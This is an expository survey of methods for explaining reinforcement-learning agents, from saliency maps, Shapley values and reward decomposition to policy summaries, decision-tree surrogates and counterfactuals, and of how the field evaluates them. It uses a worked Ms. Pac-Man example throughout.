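# Comparing explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents

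## How reinforcement-learning agents are explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have built agents that play Go and video games better than people do, and others that control robots or the plasma in a fusion reactor. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network. Someone inspecting the network would see a very long list of numbers that doesn't explain why the agent chose a particular action.

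Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why agents behave as they do. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) trace the field's growth to a programme on explainable AI at the US defence research agency DARPA, which began with classifiers and later included agents. A later survey with the same title (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. In this literature, an explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of an agent's behaviour for a person or another system to use. These accounts take many forms, including heat maps over the screen, bar charts of rewards, short films and flow charts. Researchers have not agreed on what makes one explanation better than another, so it helps to know exactly what each method computes.

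### States, rewards and Q-values

At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, such as the current screen of a video game, and takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and a new state. States are usually made up of features, such as pixels or the positions and speeds of objects. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it may give one fixed action or probabilities over the possible actions.

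Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Three further quantities follow from the return. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect when the policy chooses the first action as well. Their difference is the advantage, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write as

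$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

A positive advantage marks an action that beats the policy's own average in that state.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it collects a reward of 1, then another 1, and the game ends. If it goes right, it collects nothing for two steps and then 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of going left is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, and the Q-value of going right is $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$. If the policy goes right 80% of the time, the state's value is $0.8 \times 4.05 + 0.2 \times 1.9 = 3.62$. Going right then has an advantage of 0.43, and going left has an advantage of −1.72.

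Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn the Q-values with a neural network and take the action with the highest Q-value. Others learn the policy directly, often alongside an estimate of $V$. When an agent learns both, the policy is called the actor and the estimate of $V$ is called the critic. Several explanation methods start from Q-values, which an actor-critic agent may not have.

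Where Q-values exist, they rank the agent's actions, but a value of 4.05 against 1.9 doesn't show what the 4.05 consists of. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. Even though swerving has the highest Q-value, an onlooker can't tell whether the car was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle.

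### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier gives one answer to one picture. If it labels a photograph "robin", everything in the input that led to the label is in the photograph, and a person can check whether the influential pixels fall on the bird. This check does not prove that the classifier works as the person thinks, but it is a starting point. Agents lack this starting point because of how reinforcement learning is set up.

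One difficulty in explaining these agents is that rewards can be delayed. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that an agent's decision is part of an overarching policy and may depend on later rewards that are not visible in the current state. For example, an agent at a fork might go right to reach a reward three steps away. A list of the features that influenced the turn can be accurate and still omit that reward.

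The same paper points out that a high Q-value is ambiguous. It may mean that the action is good, or only that the state is good and any action would do. An explanation of "the agent's output" can therefore be about either the action or the state, and readers will usually assume it is about the action.

Another difficulty is that the policy affects which states occur. A classifier's outputs don't affect which photographs it receives next, but an agent's next input depends on its last action. An agent that always turns right at a certain fork never sees what lies to the left, and its training has not shaped its behaviour there. An explanation method that edits states may therefore produce a situation the agent never meets. Any average over states also covers only those the current policy visits, so it will shift if the policy changes.

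Finally, no data set holds the correct explanations, so researchers who want a reference answer have to build one into the task. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) drew a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the game screen that encoded an expert's next move. They trained agents that could succeed by copying the hint, so they knew in advance where a sound explanation should point. Juozapaitis and colleagues used a grid world small enough to calculate every Q-value exactly. Both methods work only where someone already knows the answer, and explanations are rarely needed there.

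### A junction in Ms. Pac-Man

The arcade game Ms. Pac-Man is a common and convenient test case for these methods. The player moves through a maze, eats pills and avoids ghosts. Eating one of the few power pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on the game with four sources of reward: 1 for a normal pill; 5 for a power pill; 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts; and −10 for dying.

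In a hypothetical game, Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction. A power pill is a few steps to her right, with two ghosts just beyond it, and a long row of normal pills is to her left. A third ghost is coming up the corridor below her. The agent goes right, towards the two ghosts, and a spectator wants to know why. The Q-values below, split by source of reward, are made up for this example.

| Action | Normal pills | Power pills | Blue ghosts | Dying | Q-value |
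|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 4 | 9 | −3 | 12 |
| Left | 6 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 5 |
| Down | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −6 | −4 |

An ordinary agent computes only the last column.

### Saliency maps: disturb the input and watch the output

A feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it influenced a decision. When the input is an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and related methods pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. Both kinds of method need the network's weights. Perturbation methods need only its inputs and outputs. They alter part of the input, run the agent again, and measure how much the output changes.

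Greydanus and colleagues introduced the version that most later work on agents takes as its reference point, and Huber and colleagues call it Noise Sensitivity. It takes a frame $I$ of the game and blurs it around one point:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

Here $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that is strong at the chosen point and fades around it, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The agent then processes both frames. With $\pi_u$ for the raw scores that the network gives the actions before it turns them into probabilities, the saliency of the point is

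$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad S_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I) - V(I')\bigr)^2 .$$

The first formula concerns the choice of action, and the second concerns the estimate of how well the game is going. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the step at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 blurred copies of an 80-by-80 frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They chose a blur because the older method, pasting a grey square over the image, adds edges and colour. In Pong, for example, blurring the ball makes only its exact position uncertain.

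Their agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the saliency maps hinted at the cause. Several partly trained agents responded to corridors they had already emptied and hardly at all to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward function, where they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The maps helped reveal what the agents ignored, but they could not show why, because saliency maps don't display rewards.

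Three relatives of this method come from image classification, and Huber and colleagues describe how each applies to an agent with Q-values. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of solid colour over the frame and records the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action. RISE multiplies the frame by $N$ random masks $M_i$, each of which keeps a share $p$ of the image on average, and gives pixel $\lambda$ the score

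$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

so that pixels score high if the Q-value $q$ tends to stay high when they are visible. LIME cuts the frame into patches of similar pixels, blanks out many combinations of patches, and fits a simple weighted model that predicts the agent's output from the list of patches left in place. The weights of that model are the explanation.

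SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) tries to tie the saliency map to the one action being explained. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticized earlier formulas for picking up any change at all. In their chess example, a bishop move traps the opponent's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but the earlier methods mark it as important because removing it from the board makes every Q-value drop sharply.

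SARFA corrects for this in two steps. It first converts the Q-values into shares with the softmax function and measures how much the share of the chosen action $\hat a$ falls when a feature is disturbed, turning state $s$ into $s'$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

If all Q-values drop together the shares stay put, and $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity. The second step concerns relevance. It computes the shares again with $\hat a$ left out, and measures how much the balance among the *other* actions has changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A large change means that the feature is chiefly about something else. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity term $K$:

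$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

(Huber and colleagues, in an appendix, write $K$ as the divergence itself. That would reward a feature for disturbing the other actions, the reverse of what the method is for, so anyone implementing it should follow the original.)

At the junction, the agent strongly prefers going right, which has a share of 0.999. If blurring the power pill lowers the Q-value of right from 12 to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged, the share of right drops to 0.27. The relative preference between left and down stays the same, and SARFA gives the pill a score of 0.84. If blurring the score display at the edge of the screen lowers all three Q-values by 2, Occlusion Sensitivity registers a drop, but SARFA gives the display a score of zero. Finally, if erasing the ghost in the lower corridor raises the Q-value of down to 12, equal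 to that of right, the share of right falls by half. That drop alone would make the ghost look important, but the order of left and down has also reversed, so $K$ shrinks to 0.10 and the ghost scores 0.17.

Whether that last result is right depends on what the spectator asked. The ghost below is a strong reason not to go down, but it doesn't make the route on the right any better, so someone who wants to know why the agent rejected the lower corridor will learn little from SARFA's map. The map also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the shares are calculated with exponentials. If a designer divides every reward by ten, the map will change even though the agent plays in exactly the same way.

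Each of these maps explains one action in one state. Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, LIME and SARFA need the agent's inputs and its Q-values, and Noise Sensitivity needs raw action scores or a state value. None of these methods uses the network's internals.

### Shapley values: divide the credit among features

Perturbation methods have a blind spot when two features do the same job. Take away either one and the other fills in, so both appear useless. The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a joint result among the players, avoids this by looking at every possible combination. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply it to agents under the name SVERL. The players are the state's features, and the credit of feature $i$ is

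$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr).$$

$F$ is the full set of features, $C$ runs over the subsets of $F$ without $i$, and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in $C$ are known. The formula gives the average change in the result when $i$ is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. It is the only formula that meets a short list of fairness conditions.

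Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a car that turns right at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). Two versions of the car could make this turn. The first follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. The second turns right if it sees *either* the direction or the distance, and otherwise turns at random. They behave identically when the whole sign is visible. For the first car, seeing the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1 whether or not the distance is visible, so the direction receives all the credit, 0.5, and the distance receives none. For the second car, each feature raises the probability only when it is revealed first, so each receives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$. A method that hides one feature at a time would give both of the second car's features zero.

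The example also exposes the weak joint in the method. Someone has to say what the agent would do without a feature, and an agent trained on complete states has no defined behaviour there. SVERL's answer is to average over the states that the policy actually visits and that agree with the known features:

$$\tilde\pi^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

If two features always occur together, drawing the unknown features conditional on the known ones can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses, because it carries information about one that the policy does use. The common alternative is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones. This gives an unused feature zero credit, but it requires running the agent on combinations of features that may be impossible. Both methods are valid, but they measure different kinds of influence.

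Beechey and colleagues show that earlier applications of Shapley values to agents often left unclear what the features were supposed to influence. They distinguish influence on behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the quantity to divide among the features in each case. For behaviour, it is the change in an action's probability between knowing no features and knowing all of them. For outcomes, it is the change in the return the agent actually collects when it has to act with or without the information. For predictions, it is the change in someone's *estimate* of the return, with the behaviour held fixed. In the road-sign story, both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign fully explains the behaviour but explains none of the outcome. The distance on the sign,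 which the first car ignores, can still be the best clue for a passenger predicting how long the trip will take.

Each of these explanations concerns a single state and requires more access than a saliency map. Explaining behaviour requires action probabilities and a record of the states the policy visits. Explaining outcomes requires running the agent with features missing and measuring the reward it earns. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), a conference paper that Beechey and colleagues later extended, suggests doing this over many simulated episodes. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so with more than a handful of features, users have to sample subsets at random.

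### Reward decomposition: split the Q-value into its sources

Attributions of every kind stay on the input side: they concern what the agent responds to. Reward decomposition concerns what there is to gain. It requires that the reward be a sum of meaningful parts, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, as it is in Ms. Pac-Man. Each part then has its own Q-value, and

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a).$$

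*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the same for a weighted sum, using the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. An agent that learns the parts separately can display them as bars, one for each source of reward, and choose its actions by the total.

The middle columns of the table give the bars for the junction. To explain why the agent prefers right to left, Juozapaitis and colleagues would subtract the row for left from the row for right. The difference is −4 for normal pills, +3 for power pills, +7 for blue ghosts and +1 for dying, which adds up to the gap of 7 between the two Q-values. Such a chart becomes hard to read with ten or more sources of reward, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that of all the disadvantages.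 Here the disadvantages total 4 and the blue ghosts alone contribute 7, so the spectator needs to know only that the agent gives up a row of pills because it expects to eat ghosts.

The equation above holds only if every part refers to the *same* policy, and whether this is true depends on the learning rule. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which its inventors designed to speed up learning, trains each part on a different policy. The pill part's estimates are based on the agent going on to do whatever is best for pills, and the ghost part's on it doing whatever is best for ghosts. In their grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues observed an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure and pushing against the wall until time ran out. Going up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. The separate parts' estimates for waiting included both some gold and the treasure. Although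 these estimates were incompatible, their sum exceeded the value of the treasure alone, so the agent waited.

Their remedy, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action with the highest *total* in the next state and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}).$$

(The arrow stands for a small step towards the value on the right.) For problems small enough to store in a table, they prove that the parts converge to their correct values.

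Published studies do not all follow this rule. Septon and colleagues trained their Ms. Pac-Man agents with HRA. Their bars show exactly the numbers that the agent adds up when it chooses, so they are fully faithful to how it chooses, but they may not match the rewards it goes on to collect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used a third rule, SARSA, which learns the value of the policy as it behaves during training, including its random experiments. The trained agent, which played a strategy game, never seemed to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Its bars still showed heavy predicted losses from damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies, because the predictions reflected its clumsy play during training.

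Reward decomposition explains one action or compares two. It needs a reward that can be split into parts and, usually, an agent trained with those parts from the start. A designer who can run a finished agent and log each part of the reward could also estimate $Q^{\pi}_c$ for each part after training, because it is defined for any fixed policy.

### HIGHLIGHTS: choose the moments worth watching

A spectator who understands one turn at one junction still does not know how the agent plays. Watching whole games is the obvious cure, but most of what happens in them is dull. A policy summary is a short selection of clips or states meant to show how an agent behaves in general, and the best-known way to make one is HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, rank states by what is at stake in them:

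$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

A state scores near zero if every action leads to about the same return, and high if the wrong action would be disastrous. In Ms. Pac-Man, states score high when a ghost is close or when there is a power pill or a blue ghost to eat.

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of the highest-scoring states. When a new state scores higher than the lowest-scoring entry, the algorithm replaces that entry with the new state and the stretch of play around it. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each, with ten of the 40 coming after the important state. They also required a gap of at least 50 states between clips so that a single chase would not fill the whole summary. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each candidate with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces that state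 only if the candidate scores higher. This prevents near-identical scenes, such as repeated escapes from a ghost, from filling the summary.

The junction scores $12 - (-4) = 16$, and whether it gets into the film depends entirely on what else happened in those games. The score also depends on which actions exist. Septon and colleagues' agents had nine joystick actions and gave the redundant diagonal ones low Q-values everywhere. The worst action was therefore always bad, so its Q-value was a poor measure of how dangerous the moment was. Septon and colleagues instead measured the gap between the best and second-best actions, which is 7 at the junction. The change is sensible, but it alters which states count as important. A state with one fatal action and two equally good ones scores high under the original formula and zero under the new one.

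HIGHLIGHTS covers the whole policy, or a sample of it, and needs Q-values and a simulator. It shows what the agent did in important situations but not why, so viewers have to infer the reasons.

### VIPER: train a readable copy

A surrogate policy is a simpler model that imitates the agent and that a person can read. Decision trees are the usual choice. A tree asks one question at a time, such as "is the nearest ghost less than four steps away?", and arrives at an action. Bastani and colleagues presented the standard procedure, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It runs in rounds:

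1. Let the latest tree play (in the first round, the original agent) and record the states that it reaches.
2. Look up what the original agent would have done in each of those states, and add the pairs to a growing data set.
3. Draw a new sample from the data set in which each state $s$ has the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

After the last round the designer keeps whichever tree performed best.

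The first two steps come from an older imitation method, DAGGER, and are included because a policy determines which states it reaches. A tree trained only on the original agent's games will sooner or later make a mistake and reach a position that the original would never have reached, where it has no training examples to guide it. Letting the tree play adds those positions to the data. The third step, which uses Q-values, is VIPER's own contribution. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that using Q-values makes the trees much smaller than DAGGER's, but finds that they still fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

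For an agent that always takes the best action, $V(s)$ equals the highest Q-value, so the weight is identical to the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the procedure to several agents, gives the same formula. The junction, with its weight of 16, therefore appears often in the tree's training sample for the same reason that it might appear in the film. The tree's mistakes matter less in an empty corridor.

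The spectator might get a rule such as "power pill within five steps and ghosts within eight: go towards the pill", which holds for every state that fits the description. But the rule comes from the copy, which, as Milani and colleagues stress, only approximates the original policy. The copy may also be unreadable in practice. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER lets trees grow to so many nodes that no person could run through the tree in their head, even though one can always trace the path to an action.

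VIPER explains the whole policy with a decision tree. It needs a simulator, a finite set of discrete actions, and Q-values. For an agent that has only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with $\log \pi(s,a)$. In a game played from pixels, a person or another program must also turn the screen into features such as distances, because a tree that splits on the brightness of individual pixels explains nothing.

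### Counterfactuals: change the state or change the action

People who ask why an agent went right often mean "why right and not left?" Counterfactual explanations answer that question directly. The term covers two very different kinds of explanation.

A counterfactual state is a version of the present situation, altered as little as possible, in which the agent would have done something else. For a chosen alternative action $a'$ one looks for

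$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_a Q(s',a) = a',$$

where $d$ measures how different two states are. At the junction the answer might be the same screen with the power pill gone, or with the two ghosts a little further from it. For a handful of numerical features a plain search will do, and it needs only the agent's inputs and outputs. For images the search tends to end in meaningless speckle that happens to flip the decision. Designers therefore train a second network to produce altered frames that still look like the game, which calls for a stock of recorded frames and often for access to the agent's hidden layers. Milani and colleagues also describe a freer use of such image generators by Rupprecht and colleagues, who searched for states in which the agent predicted that it would do badly and then looked at how it behaved there.

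Counterfactual outcomes show what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action in the same state. One restarts the game at the junction, forces the agent to go left instead of right, and then lets the policy take over again. Because the ghosts move partly at random, a fair comparison repeats both branches many times. The Q-value of going left is by definition the expected return of the forced branch, so the average return over these runs can be used to check the network's estimate. If the network estimates 5 for going left and 12 for going right, but the runs average 14 and 12 respectively, the agent went right by mistake, and displaying its Q-values would not have revealed the error.

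The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state, or a learned model of the environment. Published variants differ in how they report the result. Milani and colleagues cite two examples. Cruz and colleagues use the agent's memory of earlier episodes to produce statements of the form "this action gives an 85% probability of success, that one 38%". Yau and colleagues project the path the agent is set to follow. Both kinds of counterfactual concern one action at a time.

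### Similar situations and forecasts of reward

Two further methods explain an action by pointing away from it in time, one to the past and the other to the future.

The first searches a library of recorded play for the moment that most resembles the present one and shows the clip that follows:

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s' \in D} \lVert f(s) - f(s') \rVert .$$

$D$ is the library and $f$ turns a state into a list of numbers for comparison. At the junction, the spectator might see an earlier game in which Ms. Pac-Man approached a power pill with ghosts behind it, ate the pill, turned, and caught two of them. The viewer sees the behaviour directly, without a chart or formula, but the quality of the match depends on $f$. If $f$ uses raw pixels, two screens may count as alike because the maze is the same, even though the one ghost that matters has moved. If it uses the activity of the network's hidden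 layers, the match reflects what the agent distinguishes, but computing it requires the network's weights. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV uses the same kind of distance to keep similar moments out of the same summary. Retrieving similar moments requires recorded episodes but no simulator, and it explains one moment by showing others like it.

A forecast of future rewards takes the Q-value apart along the time axis:

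$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[r_{t+k+1} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\bigr].$$

An agent's value estimate can be split into terms, each the expected reward at one future step, so that a viewer can see when rewards are expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines this split with reward decomposition, so its chart shows both the kind of reward and when it is expected. The terms can be learned by starting with the immediate reward and working outwards, so that the forecast for ten steps ahead is trained on the next state's forecast for nine steps ahead. Alternatively, the Q-network can have a separate output for each future step, or block of steps, and the agent can act on the sum. Either way, the method requires further training on recorded transitions, or a new agent. Only the combined chart requires a separable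 reward.

Suppose that 4 of the 12 points for moving right come in the first ten steps, 8.5 in the next twenty, and −0.5 after that. This pattern fits an agent that eats the pill and then hunts. Another agent might reach the same 12 points by eating pills at a steady rate. The two agents would have equal Q-values for that move and could also have equal saliency maps.

### Access and scope

Saulières distinguishes model-specific methods, which suit only one type of policy, from model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a closed box. For someone explaining a real agent, a method's specific requirements matter more than this distinction, because some methods can't be used without a simulator or a reward that can be split into components. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of the spectator at the junction.

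| Method | Access it needs | What it covers | What the spectator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | Inputs and outputs | One action | Where on the screen a disturbance would change the output |
| SARFA | Inputs and all Q-values | One action | Which objects favour going right in particular |
| Shapley values | Action probabilities and visited states; a simulator for outcomes | One state | How much each feature adds to the probability of going right |
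| Reward decomposition | Separable reward, usually from the start of training | One action or a pair | That blue ghosts outweigh the lost pills |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Q-values and a simulator | Whole policy | Whether this is one of the moments that matter most |
| VIPER | Q-values or action probabilities, a simulator, readable features | Whole policy | The general rule that the move falls under |
| Counterfactual state | Inputs and outputs; for images also recorded frames and often weights | One action | What would have to differ for the agent to go left |
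| Counterfactual outcome | A simulator that can restart anywhere, or a learned model | One action | What would have followed from going left |
| Similar past situations | Recorded episodes; weights if hidden layers serve for comparison | One moment | What the agent did in such a position before |
| Forecast of rewards | Recorded transitions and further training | One action | When the reward should arrive |

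Methods from different rows can be combined. Anderson and colleagues computed a separate saliency map for each reward bar, which at the junction would let a viewer ask what on the screen accounts for the 9 points from blue ghosts. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS to pick the states and reward bars to explain them. Such combinations make methods harder to compare because the choice of states is part of the explanation, so the same bars shown for a dull corridor would teach the viewer very little.

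## Reviews of the field and the lack of agreed criteria

Few studies compare these methods. Saulières counted 238 papers that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them (23%) compare their explanations with those of another method from the field. The number with a user study is also 55. The two groups may overlap, so between 128 and 183 papers (54% to 77%) did neither. In 2022, Milani and colleagues found a similar share of user studies, in 12 of the 49 papers they reviewed (24%).

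### What the counts can and cannot show

The two reviews gathered their papers differently. Saulières started from 12 earlier surveys, followed the citations in the papers they covered, and searched Google Scholar for reinforcement learning together with words such as "explainable" and "transparent". Any paper that proposed or used an explanation method qualified, regardless of its citation count, with a cutoff year of 2024. Milani and colleagues included only published single-agent work with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal. They excluded papers that explain only the environment, then cut 92 candidates to what they call a representative sample of 49, without describing how they drew it. The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because a later version of Milani and colleagues' survey was one of the 12 that Saulières started from.

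The count of papers with user studies includes both those that asked participants to predict an agent's moves and those that only asked whether they were satisfied. Milani and colleagues criticize some studies for establishing only that people believe an explanation is useful. Moll and Dorsch (2025), who reviewed the human side of work from 2017 to 2025, found that researchers rarely measure whether an explanation improves anyone's decisions. Counting comparisons has a similar weakness, since a comparison with a weak method counts as much as one with a strong method.

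The totals also combine papers with different aims. Many of the 238 train an agent whose policy is itself readable, such as a short program or a set of rules, and their authors had more reason to compare game scores than explanations. Qing and colleagues list 21 such papers and record how each evaluated its agent. All 21 report the agent's performance and describe the explanation in a case study, which Qing and colleagues consider informal evidence. One paper tested whether users could predict the agent's behavior, one measured fidelity, and one measured robustness.

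Researchers review explanation methods for reinforcement-learning agents more readily than they test them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, another systematic review, covers 189 studies and ten earlier reviews.

### What it means to understand an agent

More comparisons would help only if researchers agreed on what to compare. They use several standards, each based on a different idea of what it means to understand an agent.

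Subjective ratings record, usually on a five-point scale, how satisfied people are with an explanation, how clear they found it and how confident they feel. They are the easiest way to assess understanding, but a plausible story can also make people feel that they understand. Ehsan and colleagues, for instance, collected explanations that people gave for moves in a game and trained a model to produce similar sentences for an agent's moves. The sentences reflect how a person would have reasoned, regardless of what the agent's network computed. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalizations may increase trust without justifying it.

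Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what actually drives the agent's decisions. This criterion treats understanding as having a true account, whether or not anyone can follow it, so a printout of every calculation in the network would score perfectly. Qing and colleagues describe two ways to measure fidelity. For a readable copy of the agent, such as VIPER's tree, the method is to measure how much the copy's policy differs from the agent's, for example by the share of states in which they choose different actions. For an explanation that identifies important moments, the method is to change the agent's actions at those moments and measure how much the return changes.

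The word covers two different claims, however, because a copy can match the agent's actions without matching its reasons. Milani and colleagues make this point about methods that convert an agent with an internal memory into a finite-state machine, a diagram of a few conditions and the steps between them. The agent acts as if it were following the diagram, but internally it does something else. A 95% match in actions would therefore be much better evidence of what the agent will do in familiar states than of why it does it.

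Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of metrics from across explainable AI, calls this property continuity and distinguishes it from consistency, which means getting the same explanation when one runs the method again. RISE draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same frame of Ms. Pac-Man will give slightly different maps. Qing and colleagues use "robustness" for a wider test that may also disturb the network's parameters.

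Stability alone is not evidence of understanding, since a method that returned the same heat map for every frame would be perfectly stable. More stability is not always better either, because an accurate explanation has to change if a ghost takes one step and the agent switches from right to left.

Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict what the agent will do. In the simplest version, a participant sees $N$ states and names an action for each, and the score is the share of correct answers:

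$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[a_i^{\text{person}} = a_i^{\text{agent}}\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (Qing and colleagues print a different formula for this "hit rate", the average squared difference between the two actions. That is a measure of error, so lower is better, and it works only for actions that are numbers, such as steering angles. Nobody can subtract "left" from "down".)

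Prediction tests treat understanding as the ability to forecast what the agent will do. The score means little without a baseline group that does the same task without explanations, because anyone can guess what Ms. Pac-Man will do in an empty corridor. A participant may also predict well from a rule of thumb, such as "it heads for the nearest power pill", without knowing the agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add the practical drawback that the test excludes explanations that mention the agent's next action, since these reveal the answer, even if users would want that information.

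Researchers do not even agree on whether prediction accuracy is a subjective or an objective measure. Qing and colleagues classify it as subjective because the data come from people. Gyevnar and Towers, who compile a list of such tests, call it objective because it scores what people do with an explanation, not what they think of it. The second usage is more helpful because the same participant can use an explanation well but rate it poorly, or the reverse.

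An engineer whose agent keeps running into ghosts may instead want an explanation that leads to a fix. Understanding then means knowing what to change. The saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues did well by this standard, since they led to the missing penalty in the reward function. Other explanations can be informative without showing the engineer what to change. Milani and colleagues discuss a method that records which training experiences most influenced a decision, and remark that it is unclear how to amend the training from that record alone. Repair is a demanding standard, and it is noisy because success depends on the engineer's skill and on how obvious the fault is.

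### Who takes part in the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 to sort tests of explanations by who takes part in them. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this division as one of the most prevalent in the literature. In an application-grounded test, experts use the explanation for the real task. For example, technicians might diagnose faults in the warehouse robots they maintain. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task, such as watching clips of Ms. Pac-Man and guessing the next move. A functionally grounded test has no human participants and scores the explanation with a formula or program as a proxy for quality.

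Saulières describes a functionally grounded test that gives the explanation to a second agent. Wäldchen and colleagues had this agent play Connect Four while seeing only the squares that a feature attribution marked as important. If the attribution picks the right squares, the agent should still win. The test is easy to repeat over many games, and no one has to judge a heat map by eye.

Each kind of test costs less than the one before it, but is also less like the situation in which someone will need the explanation. Results from warehouse technicians apply directly to warehouse technicians, while results from volunteers watching an arcade game apply to them only if the simplified task requires the same abilities. Results from a formula apply only if the property it measures helps people, and establishing that requires a study with people.

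Evaluation with experts on real tasks does not settle everything. Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people, but they also point out that people are badly placed to judge fidelity. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map highlights the background. Either the explanation method has failed, or it has correctly shown that the classifier relies on the background, and the map looks the same in both cases.

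The emptied corridors in Greydanus and colleagues' maps put observers in this position. A panel grading the maps on whether they looked sensible would have given them low marks, even though the fault lay with the agents. When an agent plays for a bad reason, a faithful explanation must look implausible, and developers need faithful explanations most for these agents.

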